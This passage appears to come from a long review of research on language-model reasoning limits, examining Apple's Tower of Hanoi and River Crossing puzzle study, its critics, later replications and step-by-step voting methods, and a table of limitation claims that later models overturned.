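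In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues use fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger groups need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it less suitable as a test of planning. That is true, but it is an odd way to describe the original problem, which was that models were marked down on puzzles with no solution. Their better reply is that most models already fail at three pairs, where a solution exists, with the first illegal move coming as early as move four. The models they tested therefore still collapse when the impossible puzzles are removed.

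It is less clear why models failed at three pairs. The team suggests that the web has few examples with more than two pairs. But the puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat is an old riddle, usually told about jealous husbands, and its solution is easy to find. The unfamiliar story about actors and agents may have made the riddle harder to recognize.

Lawsen's other explanation for the differences between puzzles is that each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the search for 11 river crossings is tiny compared with the search for 255 Hanoi moves. They are right about the number of possible states, which is at most 128 for three pairs and 3⁸ = 6,561 for eight disks. But a solver who knows the Hanoi rule doesn't search, so Lawsen's explanation still works.

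### Ten tokens a move

A Hanoi solution in the format that Apple's prompt required takes about ten tokens per move. This gives the following lengths for a single copy of the list:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 or more disks, no model could have given a full answer within 64,000 tokens, and the team has since removed those sizes. Twelve disks are a borderline case because one complete list of moves fits within the limit, but the prompt asked for the list in both the model's thinking and the final answer, and two copies come to about 82,000 tokens. At eight or nine disks, the list uses only a small part of the limit, so the limit cannot explain those failures.

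The original version of Lawsen's comment made the token limit seem far more important. It assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves so far after every move. M moves would then take 10(1 + 2 + … + M), or 5M(M + 1), tokens, and 64,000 tokens would be enough for only six or seven disks, which would have put the limit close to the observed collapse. Readers objected that models don't work this way, and Lawsen replaced the calculation. Lawsen also corrected the stated figure of five tokens per move, because the formula had used ten.

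Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and Lawsen would have listed it as first author if the preprint site's rules had allowed that. Lawsen said that the faulty assumption came from a human who had read a draft, and that Claude's own version had the correct, slower growth, although many readers blamed the model for the mistakes. The comment's reference to the Apple paper also still has the wrong identifier, that of the DeepSeek-R1 paper.

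The corrected calculation allows 12 or 13 disks, so it doesn't explain the failures at eight. Lawsen now argues that models stop early by choice, perhaps because they misjudge how much they can write. The evidence is an answer that a Twitter user posted, in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This would fit the fall in thinking tokens, because a model needs fewer tokens if it isn't going to write out hundreds of moves. But one answer cannot show how often models stopped early by choice.

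Shojaee and colleagues reply that models went wrong long before the end of the solution. The first error came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. Counting the wrong answers that broke a rule separately from those that were only incomplete would show how much of the collapse came from models stopping early.

Occasional slips would also produce early mistakes. A model that errs on one move in 100 will make its first mistake within 50 moves about 40% of the time, and will get past move 100 about 37% of the time, whatever the number of disks. At a constant error rate, it is therefore normal that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, which the team considers inconsistent.

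But a constant error rate per move does not explain the collapse. Even if Claude solved 80% of the puzzles with seven disks, compounding errors alone would still let it solve about 64% of those with eight, but it solved almost none. Something besides the number of moves must have changed. Claude may have lost track of the taller stacks or stopped working through the moves.

The team also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the collapse. It ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. R1 had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles under the usual setting, but at temperature zero it collapsed at that size. In Blocks World, the point of collapse fell from 30 blocks to four. Shojaee and colleagues write that removing the randomness "does not change the collapse". The experiment shows that unlucky token choices were not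 the main cause, but the large shift in Blocks World means that the point of collapse depends on the settings as well as the model.

### Programs instead of lists of moves

Lawsen asked four models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models used fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing every move would have taken about 328,000, and Lawsen reports "very high accuracy". Lawsen gives no scores or numbers of trials, and acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a strong statistical result. The comment also calls the four "the same models", but only one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in Apple's study.

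The same recursive program solves the Tower of Hanoi with three disks or 15, and textbooks print it, so a model may reproduce it from its training data. Writing the program shows that a model can state the method in a form that a computer can run, but not that the model can carry out the method itself, which is what Apple's puzzles required.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that tools would hide the reasoning they wanted to study. They compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. They also refer to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. They argue that a model could likewise use tools well without understanding the problem.

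The comparison with an exam is a good defence of the test, as long as the conclusion is about what a model can do unaided. The comparison with the Chinese room is less helpful, because the person in the room also executes a supplied algorithm. A model could pass such a test without understanding anything, or understand the method and still make a slip.

They also ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out steps in sequence could be expected to write complex code. The Hanoi programs are a small counterexample, since the model could not write out 255 moves without a mistake but wrote a program that produces 32,767. The team also argues that tool use would reveal little, because solutions to these puzzles are well established and probably in the training data. That argument creates a difficulty for the study, because the team chose the puzzles partly to avoid contamination.

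Some critics had suggested that the supplied algorithm made no difference because models already knew it. The team therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, where the method is less familiar, and again saw no meaningful improvement. But the pseudocode in that prompt tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution. The experiment therefore does not separate the ability to find a solution from the ability to execute one.

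A better test would supply a rule that determines every move, and the Tower of Hanoi has such a rule. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the turns in between, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk in place. Following this rule requires no search and no tracking of one's place in the recursion. Researchers later had language models complete more than a million Hanoi moves by dividing the work into single steps.

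### A replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated River Crossing and the Tower of Hanoi with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model Apple had not tested. They ran each puzzle size ten times and used only solvable river crossings.

Gemini had little trouble with River Crossing when the boat held two people, including the puzzle with three pairs. If Apple's fallback claim about River Crossing covers reasoning models in general, this result refutes it, but the claim may still hold for the models Apple tested.

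Gemini also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but Apple's team was right that a boat this size makes it a different puzzle. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 2 × 98 + 1 = 197 crossings. The result shows that Gemini can repeat a simple pattern without a mistake, but the task requires almost no planning.

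Gemini used the most tokens and succeeded least often on crossings for four and five pairs with a boat that holds three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute this to the small number of valid solutions, which is plausible. But they also say that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat that holds three have a wider choice of solutions, although by their own criterion those puzzles have none. They presumably meant a boat that holds four.

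Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. Each answer could be short, but Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. This counts against the view that models fail only because the whole solution is too long to write in one answer. The researchers attribute the failures partly to "cognition limitations".

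Their experiment does not show whether Gemini failed because it didn't understand the puzzle or because slips accumulated, since it still had to get all 255 moves right across the separate answers. Ten failures in ten trials also rule out only success rates above about 26%. Still, Gemini could produce nearly 200 correct river crossings but not 255 correct Hanoi moves. The crossings repeat every two moves, while the right Hanoi move depends on the position in the sequence. The difficulty of keeping track of the puzzle therefore seems to matter more than the number of moves.

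They also had two copies of Gemini take turns, each adding a few moves to the other's. Trouble started at four disks. In most trials the two copies made only legal moves but went back and forth endlessly. Because Gemini did better on its own, this result is better evidence about the arrangement than about the model's limits.

### A knockout blow?

The general press, including The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal, quickly covered the paper. Marcus called it "pretty devastating" to language models. He saw it as support for an argument he had made since 1998, that neural networks generalise well within the range of their training data and badly outside it. He wrote that if Claude or o3 could not solve a puzzle that AI had solved in 1957, their chances of reaching AGI seemed "truly remote".

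He acknowledged that the argument has a weakness, because many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers, which people invented precisely for long and tedious calculations. That is a reasonable goal for AGI, but with this answer he conceded the point about reasoning. If people who can reason fail with eight disks, the same failure does not show that a system cannot reason.

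Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, told Marcus that the team was not claiming that humans have no limits. He wrote that the team's case rested on the experiment that gave the models the algorithm and on the models' visible thoughts, which showed that "their process is not logical and intelligent". But the algorithm experiment is weak support for this, because a person who knows the Hanoi method can also lose their place while working through it by hand.

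The wish to combine both kinds of strength is also a reason to allow tools. A system that recognises that a puzzle will take thousands of moves and writes a program to solve it combines them in the way Marcus describes. He replies that models can do this in the best case but not reliably. A test could measure how often they succeed, but Apple's experiments did not measure this.

As in Marcus's earlier dispute with Alexander, how to interpret the results depends largely on whether an ability is all-or-nothing. If reasoning comes in degrees, a collapse at eight disks does not discredit the correct solutions for five. It shows only how far one method generalized under one set of conditions.

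Marcus also makes two practical points that do not depend on any of this. A user who sees a model solve the puzzle with four disks may wrongly think it has a general solution. An unaided language model is also a poor substitute for a good conventional algorithm.

The blogger Simon Willison thought the paper had received far more attention than it deserved, largely because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison (2025) explains that he cares whether these models are useful today, not whether they lead to AGI, and that he finds them more interesting when they have tools. Marcus replied that he could accept that the models had some use and still criticise claims that AGI is imminent. Willison admits that he only skimmed the paper. His summary, that models run out of output tokens, fits the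 largest Hanoi puzzles but not the smaller ones where the collapse began.

### What the revision changed

The Apple team's replies to its critics appear in an appendix to the revised paper, along with new experiments. These are the main changes:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | included more than 12 disks | 12 disks at most |
| River Crossing | included six or more pairs | five pairs at most |
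| Supplied algorithm | Hanoi only | Hanoi and Checker Jumping |
| Randomness | usual setting only | DeepSeek-R1 also at temperature zero |
| Blocks World prompt | asked for the "minimum sequence of moves" | asks for a sequence of moves |

The change to the Blocks World prompt addresses another of Lawsen's objections, though the appendix does not list that objection among the criticisms. The original prompt asked for a shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, but the checking program accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instruction would have put part of its effort into meeting a requirement that the program did not check.

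The revised paper, which leaves out the impossible puzzles, gives good evidence that several reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, could not reliably write out a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution or solve River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues still claim more than this, maintaining that their core findings stand and taking the second algorithm experiment as a sign of "a more fundamental failure mode in reasoning models".

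## Later experiments on long puzzle solutions

Apple's puzzles required a model to find a method and then execute it over up to several thousand moves, so a wrong list of moves did not show whether the model had failed to find the method or to execute it. Several later experiments supply the method in the prompt and test only whether the model can execute it.

### Adding up a list of numbers

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, September 2025) presented a task in which the model does not have to work out what steps to take. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. The tester then names words, and the model has to look up their numbers and keep a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57.

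With one word per turn and no written working, all but the smallest models nearly always got the first total right. But even the best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Models stayed nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. The mistakes came from having to keep a total up to date while looking up and adding numbers.

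Sinha and colleagues turn the compounding formula p^T round to get the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s, if its accuracy per step is p:

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, it gives these figures:

| Accuracy per move | Moves completed half the time | Success with 7 disks (127 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 28% | 8% | under 0.01% |
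| 99.9% | 693 | 88% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

To solve the puzzle half the time, a model can make at most about one mistake per 370 moves with eight disks, and one per 1,480 with ten. Raising accuracy per move from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it makes the solutions a model can complete ten times as long. The illusion in the paper's title is the apparent slowdown in progress on short tests, which can occur while the length of the tasks that models complete keeps growing quickly.

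### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task, but in the running-total experiment p fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation record with correct ones or with a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the record was fully correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text had little effect on their accuracy. They made more mistakes when the record contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation, since a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them. Removing older turns from the prompt helped a model they tested keep going for longer.

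Self-conditioning could explain why the models in Apple's study failed more abruptly than a constant error rate predicts. But Apple reported the collapse for reasoning models, and the Qwen3 reasoning models in this experiment did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the software deleted their chains of thought between turns, whereas a model that writes out 255 Hanoi moves has all its earlier mistakes in its context. Gemma 3 models, which wrote chains of thought that stayed in their context, did self-condition. They had not been trained for reasoning, though, so it remains unclear whether self-conditioning explains Apple's result.

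Sinha and colleagues also named many words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, no model managed more than six words. These are the results for four reasoning models:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

The team ran only 20 to 50 lists per model, so the numbers are approximate, but GPT-5's lead is far too large to be due to chance. Its result disproves any claim that language models cannot carry out more than a few hundred simple steps in one answer.

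The numbers do not carry over directly to Hanoi. At a constant error rate, an 80% chance of completing 120 steps would mean one mistake in about 540 steps, so Gemini 2.5 Pro should solve eight disks about 62% of the time. But in the replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, it consistently failed at that size. A Hanoi move is probably harder than an addition, and it depends on the exact position the previous move left, whereas numbers can be added in any order. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in principle add a whole list in parallel, so they repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where the order matters. They again found that models could do very little without written working and much more with it.

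They conclude that the models Apple tested had the right plan but failed to execute it, because they followed it correctly for many moves. This is plausible for Hanoi, but it doesn't fit River Crossing well, where most models failed on a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. A model that is right 99% of the time per move would get through 11 moves about 90% of the time, so the models more likely failed to find the solution.

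### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported a perfect solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that errs once in 1,000 moves would have less than a 1 in 10^450 chance of writing out every move correctly.

Their system, MAKER, calls the model separately for every move. Each prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which a program puts into the next prompt. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model.

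For each move, the program collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes lets through about one wrong move in a million, which leaves a 35% chance of a perfect solution for 20 disks. A lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, lets through about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer solutions need few extra votes per move.

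Voting works this well only if the model's mistakes are independent. When the team gave GPT-4.1 mini the same 10,000 positions twice, the model never got the same one wrong both times. But in the full run, a few positions caused far more mistakes than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The program discarded every answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong. This reduced the number of positions where the first two votes were both wrong.

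In this experiment, the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew for several models, including o3-mini, which Apple had also tested. Tall stacks are therefore not hard for these models when the position is in the prompt. That makes it more likely that the models Apple tested lost track of the position while writing a long answer.

The rest of MAKER's success came from people, who chose the strategy and divided the task into moves, and from software, which stored the position and counted the votes. MAKER overturns the broader claim that language models cannot serve as components of a long, exact procedure, but not Apple's claim, which was about a model that writes the whole solution itself. Unlike Kambhampati's planning method, voting needed no program with the rules of the puzzle built in.

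Meyerson and colleagues recognise that a short program also solves the puzzle, and they use the puzzle only to test reliability. They are less sure how many important tasks can be split into steps this small. They report promising first results on multiplying large numbers with a version in which the model also splits the task into steps.

### Hanoi on an interactive board

A month earlier, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had also let models make one move at a time, but got the opposite result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved the disks by calling a tool, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Both models began to fail with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution, which suggests that keeping track of the disks was not the only obstacle. They kept returning to earlier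 positions, and with eight disks they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

Su and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning is mostly the execution of fixed, highly probable patterns, but their evidence is too weak to support this. They did not repeat their trials, and the models that used the tool were versions not trained for reasoning. Each prompt also contained the full history of moves, and Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes multiply under that condition. MAKER left out the history, supplied a strategy and took votes. Any of these differences might explain its success, but neither team tested them separately on Hanoi.

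Su and colleagues also ran comparisons in which models wrote the whole solution in one answer, which provide some evidence on the older dispute about token limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, never reached their 30,000-token limit, but their accuracy still collapsed by the time the puzzle had eight disks. They may still have stopped early with tokens left, as Lawsen suggested.

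### Hard positions in Checker Jumping

Voting can fail completely when a model makes the same mistake again and again. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this in Checker Jumping, one of the other Apple puzzles. The two researchers, from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, put the strategy in the prompt and asked for one move per call, along with the board that results. These are GPT-5.2's success rates at low reasoning effort:

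| Checkers per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Pushkin and Abbé tested the models 50 times on every position in the solution. The models made almost no mistakes on most positions, but they answered a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors more likely at those positions, and one of them is enough to ruin the whole solution. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right one only 23% of the time.

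The hard positions were largely different for each model, so they are not simply the hard parts of the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining several models, which would be less likely to share a mistake. When o4-mini failed, it had usually chosen the right move but left out one R when copying a long row of red checkers. GPT-5.2 tended to add a B to a long row of blue ones. In the Hanoi puzzle, where each disk has a different number, o4-mini's mistakes were mostly wrong moves. Numbering the checkers might therefore prevent many of the errors, but Pushkin and Abbé have not tried it. The failures resemble the miscounted corridors in the simplified Sokoban test. Apple had asked only for a list of moves, so the models it tested had to keep track of the board but did not have to copy it out.

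With voting, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 100% on 14 checkers, zero on 15 and 96% on 16. A tester who tried only 14 and 15 might wrongly take 15 as the model's limit. The solution for 16 checkers, though longer, happened to contain no position that the model consistently got wrong.

In the lookahead method, the model gives several independent answers, and the program accepts them if they all agree. If they differ, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The program discards sequences that contradict the moves already made, then counts how often each option for the disputed move appears in the rest. With 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 got its hardest position right half the time when it started there and every time when it started two moves earlier. It was therefore capable of the step, but its success depended on where it started.

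The 80% result at 17 checkers came from a modified procedure. Unanimous wrong answers were so common at this size that Pushkin and Abbé took 70 votes at each position instead of 17, drawing them from a prepared pool. One solution used about 43.5 million tokens, or roughly 135,000 per move.

### Newer models on the original puzzles

None of the experiments with supplied strategies repeats Apple's main test, in which a model gets only the rules and writes the whole solution in one response. Pushkin and Abbé also tested single responses for comparison, and found that one call per move generally worked better. But their prompt contained the strategy and required the model to give the board after every move, and they ran OpenAI's models at low reasoning effort. A poor score under those conditions would not show what GPT-5.2 can do at its best.

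*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) is the closest thing to a retest. It reports results on nine puzzles, including Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing, for models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell rapidly, often abruptly, on larger ones, frequently by more than 50%. This suggests that newer models still fail once the puzzles are large enough. The abstract does not give that size for any model, which is needed to compare these models with the ones Apple tested.

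Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest. Every model whose accuracy falls has such a threshold, so finding one does not distinguish a collapse from an ordinary decline. They also expect a model that really reasons to get worse gradually, and take an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching. But a constant error rate also produces a steep drop in Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle 2% of the time.

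Two other studies use Apple's puzzles but cannot fill the gap. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) included Hanoi among 44 tasks for 101 models. To keep the token limit from causing failures, it gave models that can write 32,000 tokens at most eight disks, about where the collapse Apple reported began. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) used all four puzzles, but only to train two networks with 60 and 124 million parameters. Neither network solved any River Crossing puzzles, but this does not show what models thousands of times larger can do.

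So none of these studies is a clean retest of Apple's claim. GPT-5 did 2,176 additions in one turn and wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for Corrêa and colleagues, so the best current models can probably go well beyond eight disks. To find out how far, a tester would have to give them Apple's four puzzles at solvable sizes, with no tools or supplied strategy, at their highest reasoning effort and with enough tokens to list every move.

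## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The claims in the table below cover tasks from story problems to olympiad proofs. The months run from the claim to the first published result against it, or to the release of the model that produced the result. A range means the sources give only a year for one of the two dates.

| Claim | Strongest model tested | First result against it | Months | How the claim failed | What still holds |
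|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, August 2020: a simple story problem from 1972 is still beyond AI | GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 31 | A later model passed the same test | New everyday questions still catch some models out |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022, and Peng and colleagues, 2024: a transformer that answers at once cannot solve some large problems | None (proofs) | None | – | It has not failed | All of it, for answers without written steps |
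| Dziri and colleagues, 2023: transformers match fragments instead of learning to multiply | GPT-4 | GPT-2 Small, May 2024 | about 12 | The same kind of model succeeded with other training | Fine-tuned GPT-3 failed at sizes it had not trained on |
| McCoy and colleagues, 2023: unlikely answers are harder for models than likely ones | GPT-4 | None | – | It has not failed | o1-preview showed the same gap on ciphers |
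| Kambhampati's group, 2023: language models cannot plan | GPT-4 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 9–20 | A later model passed the test but failed longer problems | Models cannot guarantee a valid or shortest plan |
| Nezhurina and colleagues, June 2024: reasoning breaks down completely on a question about Alice's siblings | GPT-4o | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3 | A later model passed the test but failed a harder variant | o1-preview's accuracy swung between versions of the variant |
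| Chollet, June 2024: language models cannot put together a new method for an unfamiliar puzzle | GPT-4o | o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 | A later model passed the same test | Larger models without reasoning training gained little |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, October 2024: current models lack genuine logical reasoning | o1-preview | Statistical objections, 2025 | 3–14 | The test was partly faulty | Irrelevant statements lowered scores by more than chance |
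| Petrov and colleagues, April 2025: current models are inadequate for rigorous proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two systems at the IMO, July 2025 | 3 | Later models passed a similar test | Models often claim to prove false statements |
| Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025: reasoning models may be meeting fundamental barriers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini | Lawsen's comment, June 2025 | 0 | The test was partly faulty | The models tested could not reliably write out 255 Hanoi moves |
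| *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026: reasoning models adapt poorly to new domains | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5 | A later model passed the same test | On the Standard harness, Astra plays less efficiently than people |

Nine of the eleven claims failed at least in part. For six of them, a later model produced the first contrary result. This happened 31 months after the 2020 claim, but only three to six months after the claims made since 2024. The gaps have probably become shorter, but the trend looks stronger here than it is, because a claim from March 2026 can only be listed as overturned if that happened within a few months.

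### Which change did the most

Models trained for long reasoning disproved five of the six claims that later models overturned. The exception was the claim from 2020. But nearly every leading model since late 2024 has been a reasoning model, so this count doesn't show whether the training or some other change was responsible. Comparisons that hold other factors fixed are better evidence. DeepSeek-R1 did better on Apple's medium-sized puzzles than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network, and GPT-4 multiplied far more accurately when it wrote out its steps.

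Making models larger achieved less on its own. Four years of growth, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, raised the ARC score from 0% to 5%. But size still mattered once models had learned to reason, since o1-preview did far better at Blocksworld than the smaller o1-mini.

The software around a model can affect its score more than its reasoning effort does. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra gained more from the harness that preserved its reasoning between moves than from raising its reasoning effort from none to maximum on the Standard harness. But software does not explain why the claim about new domains failed, since Astra also far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness.

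*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) comes closest to showing how much each cause contributed to one improvement. WorkBench is a set of 690 office tasks, such as booking meetings and sending emails, in a simulated workplace. The best model completed 43% of them in March 2024 (GPT-4) and 98% in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5).

Part of the gain came from fixing the test. One task asked the model to push back a meeting by two hours, which would have broken the prompt's rule that no meeting may end after 6 pm. A model that correctly refused was marked wrong. Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 in the same way on the old and corrected versions, and its score rose from 49% to 57%. Faults in the test account for about eight points of the 55-point gain.

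Styles and Miller also replaced software that had to find the model's commands in ordinary text, which removed the formatting errors that dominated the 2024 results. Most of the remaining gain came with newer models, but the tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so Styles and Miller cannot tell how much of that gain is memorisation. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 completed 84% of the tasks, while GPT-5.1 completed only 60%.

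Flawed questions may explain nearly all of the accuracy loss that Mirzadeh and colleagues found when they added irrelevant statements. They never released those questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o lost about as much accuracy on them as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added statement was truly irrelevant, and 117 questions remained. On those, GPT-4o and two newer models lost at most two points, which chance could explain. GPT-4o had shown the full effect in the original study, so if this result is right, the effect came from the questions and not from a weakness that newer models have overcome.

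The filter may have made the test too easy for the models, however. It removed a statement about last month's price as ambiguous, though a careful reader would ignore it, and kept one about days off taken in an earlier month. A language model may also tend to call statements ambiguous when they mislead language models. The remaining questions would then be easy for models even if the removed ones were clear to people, so human judges would be a better check.

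### One model or all of them

The two claims that have not failed are narrow. Merrill, Sabharwal and Peng's team proved limits on what a transformer can compute before it writes any steps, and McCoy's team predicted only that some answers would be harder than others. The nine claims that failed were about whole classes of systems, such as language models, reasoning models or AI.

The measurements behind those nine claims have lasted much better than the claims, because later models can't change earlier results such as GPT-4's 2023 Blocksworld score. Some researchers have also narrowed their wording. Nezhurina's team put "complete reasoning breakdown" in a title in 2024, but called its January 2026 journal article *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026).

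Claims about the architecture need a different kind of support. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) separates failures intrinsic to the architecture from failures that occur in particular domains or when the wording changes slightly. The distinction is useful, but among the cases here only the proofs establish that a failure is intrinsic. The multiplication experiments looked like evidence of a limit of transformers until a much smaller transformer, trained differently, learned to multiply.

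Other researchers may be unable to check a result about one named model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in the study disappeared between the end of measurements on 11 June and an audit on 17 August.

Results can also change while the model's name stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with chains of exceptions, at first reported that GPT-5.4 got 7 of 11 cases right. In a later run with the same prompt format and harness, GPT-5.4 got 74 of 74. The first run used low reasoning effort and few cases, so an unannounced update to the model is only one possible explanation.

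Many abstracts leave out the model's name. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the average time between the release of the newest model family in a medical study and the study's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. Eighteen months is longer than most of the gaps in the table, so a medical study's conclusion about AI may be out of date before it is published.

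### Old failures on newer models

Retesting a whole set of old failures tells us more than a single reversal does. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reports that o1-preview, when it came out, solved every text puzzle from the newsletter's earlier articles. For example, the model recognised that 20 pairs of six-sided dice cannot add up to 250, since 40 dice reach at most 240.

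*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) is better evidence about ordinary use. The researchers tested newer models on real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The sample included conversations that had gone well, so the newer models could have done worse, which was not possible in Alexander's re-run of published failures.

Other failures have persisted. *Should I Give Up Now?* (2024) examined how people use ChatGPT for programming, first with GPT-4 and, in a later revision, with GPT-5.1. The newer model still lost track of earlier parts of the conversation and made users repeat work. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of answers were the same as without the "not" (Madrid,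 in this example). Some kinds of error can therefore remain common even when the overall failure rate falls sharply.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

The table's failure rate of nine in eleven does not generalize to all limitation claims, because these are well-known cases and a striking reversal helps make a claim well known. Suppose that later results overturn 100 of every 1,000 claims, and that 10% of the overturned claims become famous but only 1% of the others do. Ten of the 19 famous claims would then have failed, which is more than half, compared with a tenth of all claims.

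Nobody knows how many limitation claims there are. The nearest thing to a count is in *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models. It started with about 246,000 papers from leading conferences and a preprint server, dated January 2022 to March 2025, and a keyword search reduced these to 64,110. Llama 3.1 70B then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 for how much it discussed limitations. On 445 abstracts that people had also rated, the model agreed with people about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.74 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

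The model gave 14,648 papers a rating of 3 or more. Such papers made up over 30% of all research on language models by early 2025. Among the limitation papers at the conferences, reasoning was the most common topic, with 26% or 36% of papers depending on how the researchers grouped them. Among the preprints, social bias and security ranked first under one grouping method, and trustworthiness ranked first under the other.

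The table has eleven claims, fewer than one for every 1,300 of these papers. But a paper about social bias or a security flaw might not claim that a model cannot do some task, so 14,648 is not a count of limitation claims. Kostikova and colleagues classified abstracts without re-testing anything, and Gringras and Salahshoor leave re-testing to future work. To estimate the share of claims that fail, someone would have to draw claims at random from such a collection and run the original tests on current models.

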